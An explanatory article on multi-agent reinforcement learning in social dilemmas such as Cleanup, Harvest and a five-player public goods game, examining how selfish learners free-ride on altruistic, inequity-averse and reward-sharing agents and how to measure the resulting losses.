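# Free-riding by selfish learners on prosocial and reward-sharing agents

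## Social dilemmas, prosocial agents and free-riders

Free-riding means benefiting from others' cooperation without contributing to it. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the cooperators and free-riders are programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. A designer can make agents prosocial, and so get them to cooperate, by training each one on a reward that depends partly on how the others fare. A selfish learner learns only from its own reward, and when it joins a prosocial group, it may learn that the others keep working whether or not it helps.

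### Several learners in one environment

A reinforcement learner typically starts out knowing nothing about its task. At each time step it observes part of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more frequent. The agent learns to maximise its total reward over the long run, with later rewards usually counting a little less than earlier ones. For example, in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) ran games in episodes of 1,000 steps and discounted rewards by 1% per step, so a reward 100 steps away counted for a bit more than a third of an immediate one. Because nobody shows the agent how to play, it learns whatever behaviour the reward favours, which may not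 be what the designer intended.

When several agents learn together, each agent's reward depends on what the others do. The same action can earn a high reward early in training and a low one later, because the others are learning too. Leibo and colleagues took the simplest approach, in which each agent learns independently and treats the others as part of a changing environment, without modeling what they are learning. A selfish learner can therefore begin to free-ride without planning to exploit anyone. It only has to skip its share of the work a few times and still receive rewards.

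### Social dilemmas

Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, gave a classic definition of a social dilemma. Each individual gets a higher payoff by defecting (not cooperating) whatever the others do, but all are better off if all cooperate than if all defect. One of his examples is polluting one's neighbours.

A two-player game in which each player either cooperates or defects has four payoffs. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. Leibo and colleagues count the game as a social dilemma when R is greater than both P and S, steady cooperation gives the players more than taking turns exploiting each other (2R > T + S), and the players have at least one of two reasons to defect. Greed is the reason to defect against a cooperator (T > R), and fear is the reason to defect against a defector (P > S). Three textbook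 games cover the cases of greed alone, fear alone, and both together.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | fear |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | both |

Only the Prisoner's Dilemma has Dawes's first property. The wider definition, which requires only fear or greed, also includes games where a selfish learner will sometimes cooperate out of self-interest. This matters for Cleanup, discussed below.

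The account so far treats cooperation as a single choice, but an agent moving around a map can only choose actions such as walking, turning and firing. It cooperates, or fails to, over hundreds of steps, with a partial view of what the other agents are doing. Leibo and colleagues defined the sequential social dilemma for such cases. The definition starts with a game that unfolds over time and two separate sets of policies, one counted as cooperating and the other as defecting. The game is a sequential social dilemma if the average long-run payoffs from playing these policies against each other satisfy the inequalities above. The line between the two sets is partly the researcher's choice, since real behaviour comes in degrees.

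They tried this on two small games. In Gathering, two players collect apples that reappear after a delay, and each can fire a beam at the other. Two hits remove the target for a while. A hit earns no reward itself, but removing the other player leaves more apples for the shooter. Agents learned to fire often if they trained where apples were scarce or where a hit removed the target for a long time. Agents that trained where apples were plentiful mostly left each other alone. They then matched peaceful policies with aggressive ones, averaged the results, and found that most of the settings that qualified as dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and get more reward if both are near at the capture. The same procedure found all three textbook games there.

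Giving agents larger neural networks led to more defection in Gathering, where the hard skill is aiming the beam at a moving rival, and to less defection in Wolfpack, where the hard skill is hunting together. So whether a learner cooperates depends both on the payoffs and on which behaviour is harder to learn, which a payoff table doesn't show.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Much of the work on prosocial learners uses two games that Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) set out for five players in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Both take place on a grid, and a player gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats.

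In Cleanup, apples grow in a field some way from a river. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 on each step until it covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and at 40% they stop growing. The episode begins at that level, so nobody can eat until somebody cleans. Cleaning earns no reward, and it takes the cleaner away from the apples because the cleaning action works only at short range. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), by Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, presents a suite of multi-agent test games from DeepMind. Its version of Cleanup has seven players, and apples grow fastest when just two of them clean at once. A group can therefore do very well with most of its members in the field, and the conflict is over who has to clean.

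In Harvest, an eaten apple grows back with a probability that depends on how many other apples remain within two squares of it. Hughes and colleagues set the chance per step at 0.05 with three or more neighbours, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one and zero with none. Later versions use lower probabilities. *SocialJax* (2025), a faster reimplementation by Guo, Shi and colleagues, uses 0.025, 0.005, 0.001 and zero, so an apple takes an average of 40 steps to grow back with three or more neighbours and 1,000 steps with one. A patch that loses its last apple never regrows. An agent alone on the map would have no reason to take that last apple, except near the end of the episode. When other agents are present, each has a reason to eat it before another does, as *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) explains.

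Economists would call Cleanup a public goods problem, in which an individual gives up reward to provide something everybody shares, and Harvest a commons problem, in which everybody can draw down a shared stock. In both, defecting brings immediate reward and the damage comes later, which makes the connection hard to learn. In the 2018 version, agents can also retaliate with a fining beam that takes 1 unit of reward from the agent that fires it and 50 from the target.

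Selfish learners do badly in both Cleanup and Harvest. When Guo and colleagues trained seven agents in SocialJax on individual rewards, the mean return in Cleanup was 0 because nobody cleaned enough for apples to grow. With a team reward, where every agent trained on the same group total, it was 970. In the open version of Harvest, the mean return was 67 with individual rewards and 420 with a team reward. These results support prosocial training, but every agent in a group had the same kind of reward.

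### How to read a Schelling diagram

Payoff tables get unwieldy with more than two players, so researchers mostly replace them with a diagram that goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. His *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) studies choices between two options where each person's payoff depends on how many others choose the same way. It opens with hockey players who go without helmets, many of them because they believe a helmet would put them at a disadvantage.

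The horizontal axis of a Schelling diagram gives x, the number of other players who cooperate. The curve C(x) shows what a player earns by cooperating, and D(x) shows what it earns by defecting. The higher curve at a given x shows which choice earns the player more. *Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021) gives an example with five other players in a game of the Stag Hunt type. When three of the five cooperate (x = 3), a newcomer earns about 800 by cooperating and about 490 by defecting, so even a selfish newcomer does better to cooperate.

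Fear appears at the left of the diagram, where D lies above C when few others cooperate. Greed appears at the right, where D lies above C even though nearly everyone cooperates. For an N-player game to be a social dilemma, Hughes and colleagues require fear, greed or both. They also require that a player does better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and better than when it is the only one cooperating.

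In a game like Cleanup, the curves can't be calculated, so researchers have to measure them from play, using agents that cooperate and agents that defect. Hughes and colleagues produced these agents by altering the environment. In Cleanup they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small group reward, and in Harvest they barred some agents from picking where apples were sparse. SocialJax uses agents trained on team reward as cooperators and agents trained on individual reward as defectors. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, used a language model for all five players in an extended version of each game, and told some of them to care about the group and the others to care only about their own score.

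The results for Cleanup agree fairly well that the problem is greed. In SocialJax, apples grew only when there were at least three cooperators, and once enough others were cleaning, an agent got more reward by staying in the orchard. The 2026 diagram shows no fear incentive. Because apples grow only if someone cleans, a lone cooperator among defectors got more reward than a defector in a group of defectors. People seem to face the same incentives, since *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reports the greed pattern for human players as well as learning agents.

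The results for Harvest are less settled. In SocialJax, an agent did better to cooperate when all its partners cooperated and better to defect once some of them defected, which is fear without greed. The 2026 version has both fear and greed, since defecting earns more reward however many partners cooperate. The two versions differ in their rules, but also in their cooperators, and not wanting to clean is a different failing from wanting to eat first. A Schelling diagram describes a game together with the policies that played it, so it's risky to cite one as a description of the game alone.

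A single defector also does more damage in open Harvest than in Cleanup, where one free-rider leaves the river only a little dirtier. In open Harvest, SocialJax found that one defector was enough to cut the others' returns severely, because it eats the last apple that the cooperators had left in a patch, and the patch never recovers.

### A five-player game with exact numbers

The same conflict arises in a much simpler game without a map. Five agents each hold 1 unit, which they can keep or contribute. Each contribution returns m = 0.4 units to every agent, including the contributor. The group therefore receives 2 units in total, but the contributor gives up 1 unit and gets back only 0.4.

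Economists call this design the linear public goods game and have used it for decades. *Fairness views and cooperation under varying levels of economic inequality* explains that the game is a dilemma whenever m lies between 1/N and 1, because the group gains from each contribution if m is above 1/N, while the contributor loses if m is below 1. With five players, this range is 0.2 to 1. The value 0.4 is an ordinary choice in laboratory experiments. *The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a brain-stimulation experiment, used it for groups of four people with 20 tokens each.

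If k of the 5 agents are selfish and keep their unit while the others contribute theirs, each contributor earns 0.4 × (5 − k). Each selfish agent earns the same amount plus the 1 unit it kept.

| Selfish agents (k) | Each contributor earns | Each selfish agent earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 6 |
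| 5 | – | 1.0 | 5 |

In this table, a selfish agent earns exactly 1.0 more than a contributor in the same group. But a contributor that switches gains only 0.6, because its own contribution disappears from the pot. Going from k = 1 to k = 2, for example, the switching agent's payoff rises from 1.6 to 2.2. In Schelling's terms, C(x) = 0.4(x + 1) and D(x) = 1 + 0.4x, which are parallel lines 0.6 apart. The game therefore has fear and greed at every point, and a selfish learner should end up keeping its unit whatever the others do.

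Each switch also lowers every other agent's payoff by 0.4, whether or not that agent is selfish. A lone selfish agent earns 2.6, but by k = 3 even the selfish agents earn 1.8, less than the 2.0 that everyone earned when all contributed.

At k = 3, each contributor earns 0.8, less than the 1.0 they would earn if the whole group were selfish. Up to k = 2, contributors still earn more than they would under universal selfishness, so it takes three contributors for contributing to beat general defection. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, call this sort of number the minimum viable coalition, and note that dilemmas with a larger one generally need more coordination to resolve. The group total still rises by 1 with every contribution, even at k = 4, so someone who looks only at the total would want the last contributor to carry on, even though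 that contributor earns 0.4 a round.

The five-player game is a harsher test for exploited cooperators than the video games can be. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques et al., 2018) plots Schelling diagrams for its versions of Cleanup and Harvest, and in both, even exploited cooperators earn more than they would if everyone defected. A cleaner whom nobody helps still gets some apples. The five-player game also leaves out the learning problems, since it has no beam, no river to find, and no delay between an act and the harm it does.

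### Own reward, training reward and payment

The table shows each agent's own reward, which is the reward it receives from the environment. A prosocial agent trains on its own reward plus a term for the other agents, such as a weight on their rewards, a share in a common total or a penalty for unequal outcomes. Hughes and colleagues make the same distinction between "extrinsic" and "subjective" reward. Agapiou and colleagues call any added signal a pseudoreward and, in the cooking games where they offer one, tell users to switch it off at test time.

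If the four contributors in the group with one selfish agent train on the group total, each has an own reward of 1.6 and a training reward of 9. A contributor that stopped contributing would raise its own reward to 2.2 but lower its training reward to 8, so it learns to keep contributing. Contributing gives it the higher training reward however many of the other agents are selfish. A plot of training reward would show a fall from 10 to 9 when the selfish agent replaced a contributor, but it wouldn't show that each remaining contributor had lost 0.4 while the selfish agent earned 0.6 more than the agent it replaced. Free-riding is visible only when gains and losses are measured in each agent's own reward.

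Valuing another agent's reward also differs from sharing reward with it, because a preference changes the prosocial agent's behavior without transferring any reward. In the reward exchange that SocialJax implements, each agent keeps a fixed share of what it earns and splits the rest equally among its partners. This works well when everyone shares, but an agent that keeps all its reward benefits from the others' sharing as well as from their contributions. Suppose the four contributors above keep 80% and the selfish agent keeps everything. Each contributor gives away 0.32, receives 0.24 from the other three and ends with 1.52, while the selfish agent's reward rises from 2.6 to 2.92.

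Transferring reward to a selfish learner can also change its incentives. Contributing lowers a selfish agent's reward by 0.6 in this game, so if it received more than 0.6 on condition that it contributed, it would learn to contribute without caring about anyone else. The other four agents' prosocial preferences can't do this by themselves, however strong they are, because they aren't part of the selfish learner's reward.

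Agents in a trained prosocial population cooperate with each other. Anyone who plans to deploy them among agents trained by other people needs to know whether they will still cooperate once selfish learners arrive, and who will be worse off if they do.

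## Choosing how an agent values the rewards of others

How a prosocial agent treats a selfish learner depends first on how its designer wrote the training reward. Researchers mostly use one of four forms: a weight on the other agents' rewards, a team reward, a target for the split between the agent and the others, or a penalty for unequal rewards. These forms require different information and lead to different behaviour once an agent stops contributing. The difference in behaviour is easy to check in the five-player game.

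### Altruism weights and team rewards

The simplest form adds the other agents' rewards to the agent's own, multiplied by the altruism weight λ:

training reward = own reward + λ × (sum of the others' rewards)

The agent is a selfish learner when λ = 0, and when λ = 1 it counts everybody's reward as much as its own, which gives a team reward. The only information it needs about the others is the sum of their rewards.

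To see how large λ has to be, suppose an agent in the five-player game contributes its unit. Its own reward changes by m − 1 = −0.6, and the others' rewards rise by (N − 1)m = 1.6 in total. Contributing therefore changes the training reward by 1.6λ − 0.6, and the agent has no reason to keep its unit if

λ ≥ (1 − m) / ((N − 1)m) = 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.375

At exactly 0.375 it is indifferent, so a designer would choose a somewhat higher value.

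This condition doesn't depend on what the other agents do. Suppose λ = 0.5. If the other four all contribute, the agent's training reward is 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.0 when it contributes and 2.6 + 0.5 × 6.4 = 5.8 when it doesn't. If none of them contributes, its training reward is 0.4 + 0.5 × 5.6 = 3.2 when it contributes and 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.0 when it doesn't. Contributing is better by 0.2 in both cases. In the second case, though, contributing reduces the agent's own reward from 1.0 to 0.4 and gives the free-riders a total of 1.6, which the agent counts as good. The altruist is exploitable because a selfish learner can withhold its own contribution without losing the altruist's.

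The condition is this simple because every contribution in the five-player game is worth the same, however many others contribute. Some games need several cooperators at once. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* that pollution in seven-player Cleanup falls only if at least two agents clean at the same time. An altruist that has learned this has little reason to clean alone, so if all the other agents were selfish, they would gain less from its presence. One or two free-riders among several cleaners would still get the full benefit.

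### Social Value Orientation

Social Value Orientation, a concept from social psychology, expresses an agent's concern for others as an angle. At 0° the agent cares only about its own reward, and at 90° only about the others' rewards. Two formulas go by this name, and agents that use them respond differently to free-riders.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses a linear version, which adds w × (cos φ × own reward + sin φ × average of the others' rewards) to the agent's own reward, where φ is the angle and w the strength. This is an altruism weight in another notation, but however large w is, the others' average never counts for more than tan φ times the agent's own reward. In the five-player game, contributing lowers the agent's own reward by 0.6 and raises the others' average by 0.4, so the agent contributes only if tan φ is above 1.5, which means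 an angle above 56.3°. At 45°, the added term weights the two rewards equally, but the agent never contributes because it weighs its own loss against the others' average gain, not their total gain.

In the other version the angle is a target. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, compute an observed angle, the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own, and penalise the agent for missing its target:

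training reward = own reward − w × |target angle − observed angle|

An observed angle of 45° means the agent's reward equals the average reward of the others. In the five-player game, the observed angle depends on what the agent does and on how many of the other four players free-ride.

| Free-riders among the other four | Angle if the agent contributes | Angle if it keeps its unit |
|---|---|---|
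| 0 | 45.0° | 31.6° |
| 1 | 49.1° | 33.4° |
| 2 | 54.8° | 35.8° |
| 3 | 62.7° | 39.4° |
| 4 | 74.1° | 45.0° |

With a target of 45°, contributing brings the agent closer to the target as long as at most one of the others free-rides, so a large enough w will make it contribute. With two free-riders, it misses the target by 9.8° if it contributes and by 9.2° if it doesn't. Keeping the unit then gives it more reward and a smaller penalty, so it stops contributing whatever the value of w. With a target of 90°, contributing always brings the agent closer, by an amount that grows from 13.4° with no free-riders to 29.1° with four, so its incentive to contribute is strongest when everyone else free-rides.

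The last row also shows that a group in which nobody contributes meets a 45° target perfectly. This may help explain a result from McKee and colleagues, who trained populations of 30 agents in random groups of five. In Cleanup, the collective return was −9.9 when every agent had a target of 0°, 1.1 at 45° and 564 at 90°. But they had tuned w on populations of 90° agents, so the penalty may have been too weak for the others. In HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate apple patches, the returns for the same three targets were 588, 666 and 1,553.

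Unlike an altruism weight, a target angle depends only on the ratio of rewards. If a designer doubles every reward in the game, the gain from defecting doubles but the penalty for missing the angle stays the same, so the designer has to retune w, the penalty's weight, for each game.

### Inequity aversion over time

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed inequity aversion in 1999 for games with a single round. It takes two penalties from the agent's own reward:

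training reward = own reward − α × (average shortfall behind the others) − β × (average lead over the others)

An agent's average shortfall is the total amount by which better-off agents' rewards exceed its own, divided by N − 1. Its average lead is the total amount by which its reward exceeds those of worse-off agents, also divided by N − 1. Both calculations require each agent's individual reward, since a total or an average wouldn't show who is ahead.

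In a video game, agents earn their rewards on different steps, so an agent that eats an apple is ahead of the others on that step even if they all eat equally often. Hughes and colleagues solved this by comparing smoothed rewards. On each step, an agent's smoothed reward is its previous smoothed reward times a decay factor below 1, plus the reward it has just earned. With a decay factor of 0.95, an apple eaten 20 steps ago still counts for 0.36. They let every agent observe every other agent's smoothed reward on each step, which is a demanding requirement when somebody else has built the other agents.

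A weight on smoothed rewards can be far smaller than λ and still have a strong effect, because smoothing counts each reward over many steps. At a decay factor of 0.95, a single apple adds a total of about 20 to the smoothed reward across those steps. In Mohamed and colleagues' tests on three-player Cleanup, the altruists with the highest collective return put a weight of just 0.01 on the others' average smoothed reward.

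An inequity-averse agent that contributes alongside a free-rider gets less reward than the free-rider. Envy then gives it a reason to stop contributing, or to punish the free-rider if the game allows punishment. Guilt gives it a reason to contribute only while it would otherwise be ahead, so its choice depends on how many of the others contribute.

### How much weight a game needs

Two measures generalise the 0.375 threshold to other games. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add a fraction of the group's total reward to each player's own reward. The selfishness level is the smallest fraction at which some outcome with the highest possible total becomes a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing its choice alone. When only one outcome has the highest total, the level is the largest ratio of the defector's gain to the group's loss among the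 profitable defections from that outcome. In the five-player game a defector gains 0.6 and the group loses 1, so the level is 0.6. Their formula for public goods games, (1 − c/N)/(c − 1), also gives 0.6 for N = 5 players and a total return of c = 2 on each unit contributed.

The group total includes the agent's own reward, so a fraction a of the total corresponds to an altruism weight of a/(1 + a). With a = 0.6, the weight is 0.6/1.6 = 0.375, as before.

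*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same reward exchange that SocialJax implements, in which every agent keeps a share s of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest s at which cooperating is each agent's best choice whatever the others do. In the five-player game, a contributor loses 0.6s from the part it keeps and gains 0.4(1 − s) from what the others transfer to it, so s can be at most 0.4. At that level, an agent keeps 0.4 of its own reward and receives 0.15 of each partner's. It therefore weighs a partner's reward at 0.15/0.4 = 0.375 of its own, so this measure agrees with the earlier ones.

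The same threshold looks quite different from one notation to the next, and a reported weight means little without its formula.

| Training reward | Break-even value in the five-player game |
|---|---|
| own + λ × sum of others | λ = 0.375 |
| own + w × average of others | w = 1.5 |
| own + a × group total | a = 0.6 |
| (1 − b) × own + b × group average | b = 0.75 |
| (1 − d) × own + d × sum of others | d = 0.273 |
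| s × own + (1 − s) × average of others | s = 0.4 (a maximum) |

A larger group can raise or lower the threshold. If the total return on a contribution stays at 2 while the group grows from 5 to 100, each member's share shrinks and the required λ rises to 0.495. If each member's return stays at 0.4, ten agents need a λ of only 0.167, because a contribution now helps nine others. Some games have an infinite selfishness level, which means no λ below 1 is enough. Apt and Schäfer show this for a tragedy of the commons where players choose how much of a shared resource to use. When total use is at the level that is best for the group, taking slightly more barely reduces the group's total payoff but still benefits the taker.

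The two measures agree on the five-player game, where defecting always gains 0.6, but disagree on the Stag Hunt. Two players who both hunt the stag are already at an equilibrium with the highest total reward, so the selfishness level is 0. The self-interest level is 2/3, which corresponds to λ = 0.5, because this measure requires hunting the stag to be the best choice even when the partner doesn't. Anyone expecting selfish partners may prefer that guarantee, but an agent with λ above 0.5 keeps hunting the stag even if its partner never joins in, and earns 0 when it could have earned 1.

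A selfish agent can also break cooperation based on payments in cases where cooperation based on valuing others' rewards would survive. Suppose one selfish agent in the five-player game accepts payments but makes none. A contributor then gets back a share of the gains of only three partners, and the largest share s of its own reward that it can keep while still benefiting from contributing falls from 0.4 to 1/3. With two such agents the limit is 1/4, and with three it is 1/7. Agents that had agreed to keep exactly 0.4 would stop contributing as soon as one partner kept everything, while agents that valued each other's rewards at 0.375 or more would continue.

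An agent can sometimes value the rewards of fewer partners. Willis and colleagues compare two three-player games in which cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and gives its partners a total of 3. If the partners split the benefit equally, each player can keep at most 3/5 of its reward and still have reason to cooperate. If one partner gets it all, each player can keep up to 3/4, as long as it shares the rest only with the player whose choice affects it. In the five-player game everyone benefits equally from a contribution, so such targeting doesn't help. An altruist could leave known free-riders out of its sum, but its contribution would still benefit them, and it would need a λ of 0.5 to contribute with one free-rider in the game, 0.75 with two and 1.5 with three.

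For video games, Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level by training. They first trained selfish agents, adding players one at a time up to seven, and then made the agents exchange increasing shares of their reward until the collective return stopped improving. This order makes the test harder because the agents have to unlearn selfish habits. In Harvest, the mean return rose from 295 to 540 when each agent's share of its own reward fell from 0.33 to 0.29, which means the agents needed an altruism weight λ between 0.33 and 0.40. In Cleanup, they needed a λ between 0.40 and 0.50, but this estimate is less certain. It is based on five training runs and a rise in return from 4,173 to 4,613 with a p-value of 0.06, which was significant only because the researchers had set the threshold at 0.1.

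In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, exchanging reward instead slightly lowered the collective return. Some mushrooms in this game reward only the eater, and others reward everybody. Eating the shared mushrooms is in each agent's own interest, despite the apparent dilemma, because they regrow as more of the same kind, which reward every agent when others eat them. Selfish learners failed to discover this unless they started in smaller groups. Poor results from selfish learners are therefore not enough to show that a game needs prosocial agents.

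### Team rewards and lazy agents

A team reward is above the threshold in any game where cooperating raises the group total, but it is hard to learn from because it also depends on what the other agents did. Each agent has to work out which part of the reward its own actions caused, which researchers call the credit-assignment problem.

In the five-player game, an agent's contribution raises its training reward by 1 under a team reward. If each of the other four agents contributes at random half the time, their choices make that reward vary with a standard deviation of 1, which is as large as the effect of the agent's own contribution. In a group of 100, with the total return on a contribution still at 2, the effect is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 5. An agent that does nothing while its partners do well also receives a high reward, so it may learn to keep doing nothing, which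 is known as the lazy-agent problem.

Giving some extra weight to an agent's own reward may help. When Willis and colleagues trained new groups in Harvest and Cleanup, groups at the estimated self-interest level did better than groups with a team reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that this is partly because credit assignment is easier. That can't be the whole explanation, because contributing barely raises the training reward when the weight is close to the threshold. At λ = 0.4 in the five-player game, it adds only 0.04, which is very hard to detect. The benefit in Harvest and Cleanup probably comes from skills such as finding apples, for which an agent's own reward is a clearer signal.

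Hughes and colleagues say that simply optimising group reward fails because of lazy agents. Yet team rewards produced high returns in both Cleanup and Harvest in SocialJax, so the failure isn't inevitable. The problem may also be an uneven division of work rather than a low total reward. The all-90° populations of McKee and colleagues had the highest returns of any uniform population, but on an equality scale where 1 means identical rewards they scored 0.29 in HarvestPatch and 0.41 in Cleanup. Most agents did the work and a few collected the apples, even though those few preferred others to have them. A population can therefore split into workers and beneficiaries without any selfish learners. Mixing different angles in one population raised equality in both games at the higher average angles.

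Doing nothing can even be an agent's best policy. In Harvest, seven agents with a team reward earned less in total than one agent did alone. Willis and colleagues point out that all seven would have been better off if six had stood in an empty corner while the seventh harvested. In Cleanup, one of their agents became a full-time cleaner and ate no apples. Because these agents transferred rewards to each other, the cleaner still received a share of the reward from every apple. If they had only valued each other's rewards, the cleaner's own reward would have been zero.

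### Estimating rewards that an agent can't see

All four preferences need information about other agents' rewards. A designer can usually look these up in a simulation, but not for agents that other people have trained. Mohamed and colleagues tested a method that estimates the rewards instead. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions. During training it also receives the other agents' observations and actions and applies the same model to them, in effect estimating what it would have earned in their place. The estimates then go into an ordinary altruistic, Social Value Orientation or inequity-averse preference.

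The agent can use the estimates to add the social term to its training reward. It can instead leave the reward unchanged and use them to adjust how strongly each action affects learning, so that an action gains credit when the others did better than expected after it. The first method has an optional look-ahead, which adds the future reward that the agent would expect if it were in the other's position.

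The experiments used Escape Room and Cleanup with five agents each, and Harvest with seven. In Escape Room, an agent loses 1 for pulling a lever, and if at least three agents pull at once, each agent waiting at the door gets 10. The best possible total is 17, with three agents pulling and two at the door. Each cell below gives the collective return, then the return of the worst-off agent, averaged over eight training runs.

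| Agents | Escape Room | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −0.3 / −0.3 | 248 / 5 | 211 / 28 |
| Altruistic, true rewards | 17.0 / −1.0 | 1,530 / 0 | 657 / 0.6 |
| Altruistic, estimated rewards | 15.7 / −1.0 | 1,286 / 83 | 416 / 8.5 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17.0 / −1.0 | 964 / 96 | −1,935 / −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards with look-ahead | 17.0 / −1.0 | 1,353 / 252 | 271 / 0.3 |

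In this table, the inequity-averse agents used the first method, and the altruists that used estimated rewards used the second. Estimates were enough for agents to cooperate in all three games, though the altruists did clearly better with true rewards in Harvest. The large negative return there comes from agents firing fining beams at each other.

The worst-off agent's results differ considerably from the totals. In Cleanup, altruists with true rewards had the highest total in the table, but the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards had a total about 12% lower, but they shared both the cleaning and the apples almost equally. In Harvest, the worst-off agent in every prosocial group in the table earned less than the worst-off selfish learner, which earned 28.

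In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents did better with estimated rewards than with true ones, but most of this advantage probably came from the look-ahead, which only the agents with estimates had. It roughly doubled their return. Without it, an agent that has just eaten appears far better off than one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples too. With a strong guilt penalty, agents given the true rewards stopped eating altogether.

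That same component failed when agents could see only a 15 × 15 window of the map. In Cleanup, the inequity-averse agents' return fell to zero, although their reward estimates were as accurate as before. Adding the look-ahead to agents with true rewards also destroyed their cooperation. The altruistic agents using estimated rewards still collected about 1,280 apples, so the altruistic version looks safer for deployments where agents have a limited view.

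In Escape Room, the same three agents lost reward by pulling the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues therefore gave agents a record of everyone's estimated past returns and reduced the value of further gains for those who had been ahead. In the inequity-averse version without look-ahead, the worst-off of five agents then earned 1.3 per episode and the total fell to 13.1. Different agents now took the loss at different times, but they didn't coordinate. Exactly three pulled the lever on the first step in only 18% of episodes, about as often as if they had chosen independently.

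Escape Room also shows that an altruist can have a reason not to pull. If two others are pulling and two are at the door, a third agent that pulls loses 1 and gains the others 20 in total, so any λ above 0.05 makes pulling worthwhile. If nobody else pulls, no λ makes it worthwhile.

All the agents in each of these groups had the same kind of preference, so the experiments didn't include a selfish learner. The method could estimate a selfish learner's reward from its behaviour if the learner earns reward for the same events. But a better estimate wouldn't protect an altruist, which would still count each apple the free-rider eats as a gain.

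## Measuring what prosocial agents lose and what the group keeps

Measuring how much free-riding harms a prosocial population takes more than one number, because a group can do fairly well in total while its prosocial members do badly.

### Group totals and individual losses

Five measures cover most of what a designer needs, all of them in own reward:

- The collective return is the sum of everyone's rewards.
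- The mean reward of each type is an average over the prosocial agents and, separately, over the selfish ones.
- The gap is the selfish mean minus the prosocial mean in the same group.
- The exploitation loss is what a prosocial agent earns when all its partners are prosocial, minus what it earns in the mixed group.
- The shortfall is what an agent earns in an all-selfish group, minus what a prosocial agent earns in the mixed group. If it is negative, the prosocial agent is still better off than it would be if everyone were selfish.

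All five follow from the payoff table of the five-player game.

| Selfish agents (k) | Collective return | Prosocial mean | Exploitation loss | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

A group of three selfish agents and two contributors is a partial success by total earnings, since it earns 7, 40% more than the 5 that an all-selfish group earns. The selfish agents take 5.4 of the 7, which leaves the contributors with 0.8 each.

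The exploitation loss is positive once there is one selfish agent, but the shortfall only becomes positive at k = 3. Before that point, a designer has little reason to make the contributors stop contributing. The gap is the same in every mixed group, so it doesn't measure how badly off the contributors are. It is more relevant to whether selfish behaviour will spread.

A group can also get a high collective return because one agent never learned the game. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation* reports runs of Harvest in which one agent failed to collect any apples. The collective return was very high because one fewer agent was over-harvesting, and the researchers excluded such runs from their main results.

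When agents specialise, the prosocial agents' average reward can hide the exploitation loss. Suppose a Cleanup group has one full-time cleaner that earns 0 and four harvesters that earn 100 each, an average of 80. If a selfish learner replaces the cleaner and the river gets dirtier, each harvester's reward might drop to 85. The prosocial average would then rise from 80 to 85, even though every remaining prosocial agent lost 15. Comparing only the agents present both before and after the replacement avoids this problem.

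Measuring an altruist's outcome by its training reward can hide its loss. In the group with three selfish agents, an altruist with λ = 0.5 receives a reward of 0.8 and the group's total is 6.2, so its training reward is 0.8 + 0.5 × 6.2 = 3.9. If nobody contributes, its training reward is 3.0. The altruist therefore appears 30% better off in the group with three selfish agents, although its own reward is 20% lower.

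Comparing training rewards across different values of λ is even worse. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) shows that when all agents are equally altruistic, the sum of their altruistic objectives is the ordinary total times a constant. For five agents, that constant is 1 + 4λ. In the five-player game, every agent still keeps its unit when λ rises from 0 to 0.3, but the sum of training rewards goes from 5 to 11. Chen and colleagues measure all outcomes in the original costs because what a player cares about doesn't change how well the system performs.

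### Equality of reward and equality of work

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) introduced four measures that later work on these games often borrows. One is the collective return. Another is equality, which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

Gini = (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all ordered pairs of agents) / (2 × N × total reward)

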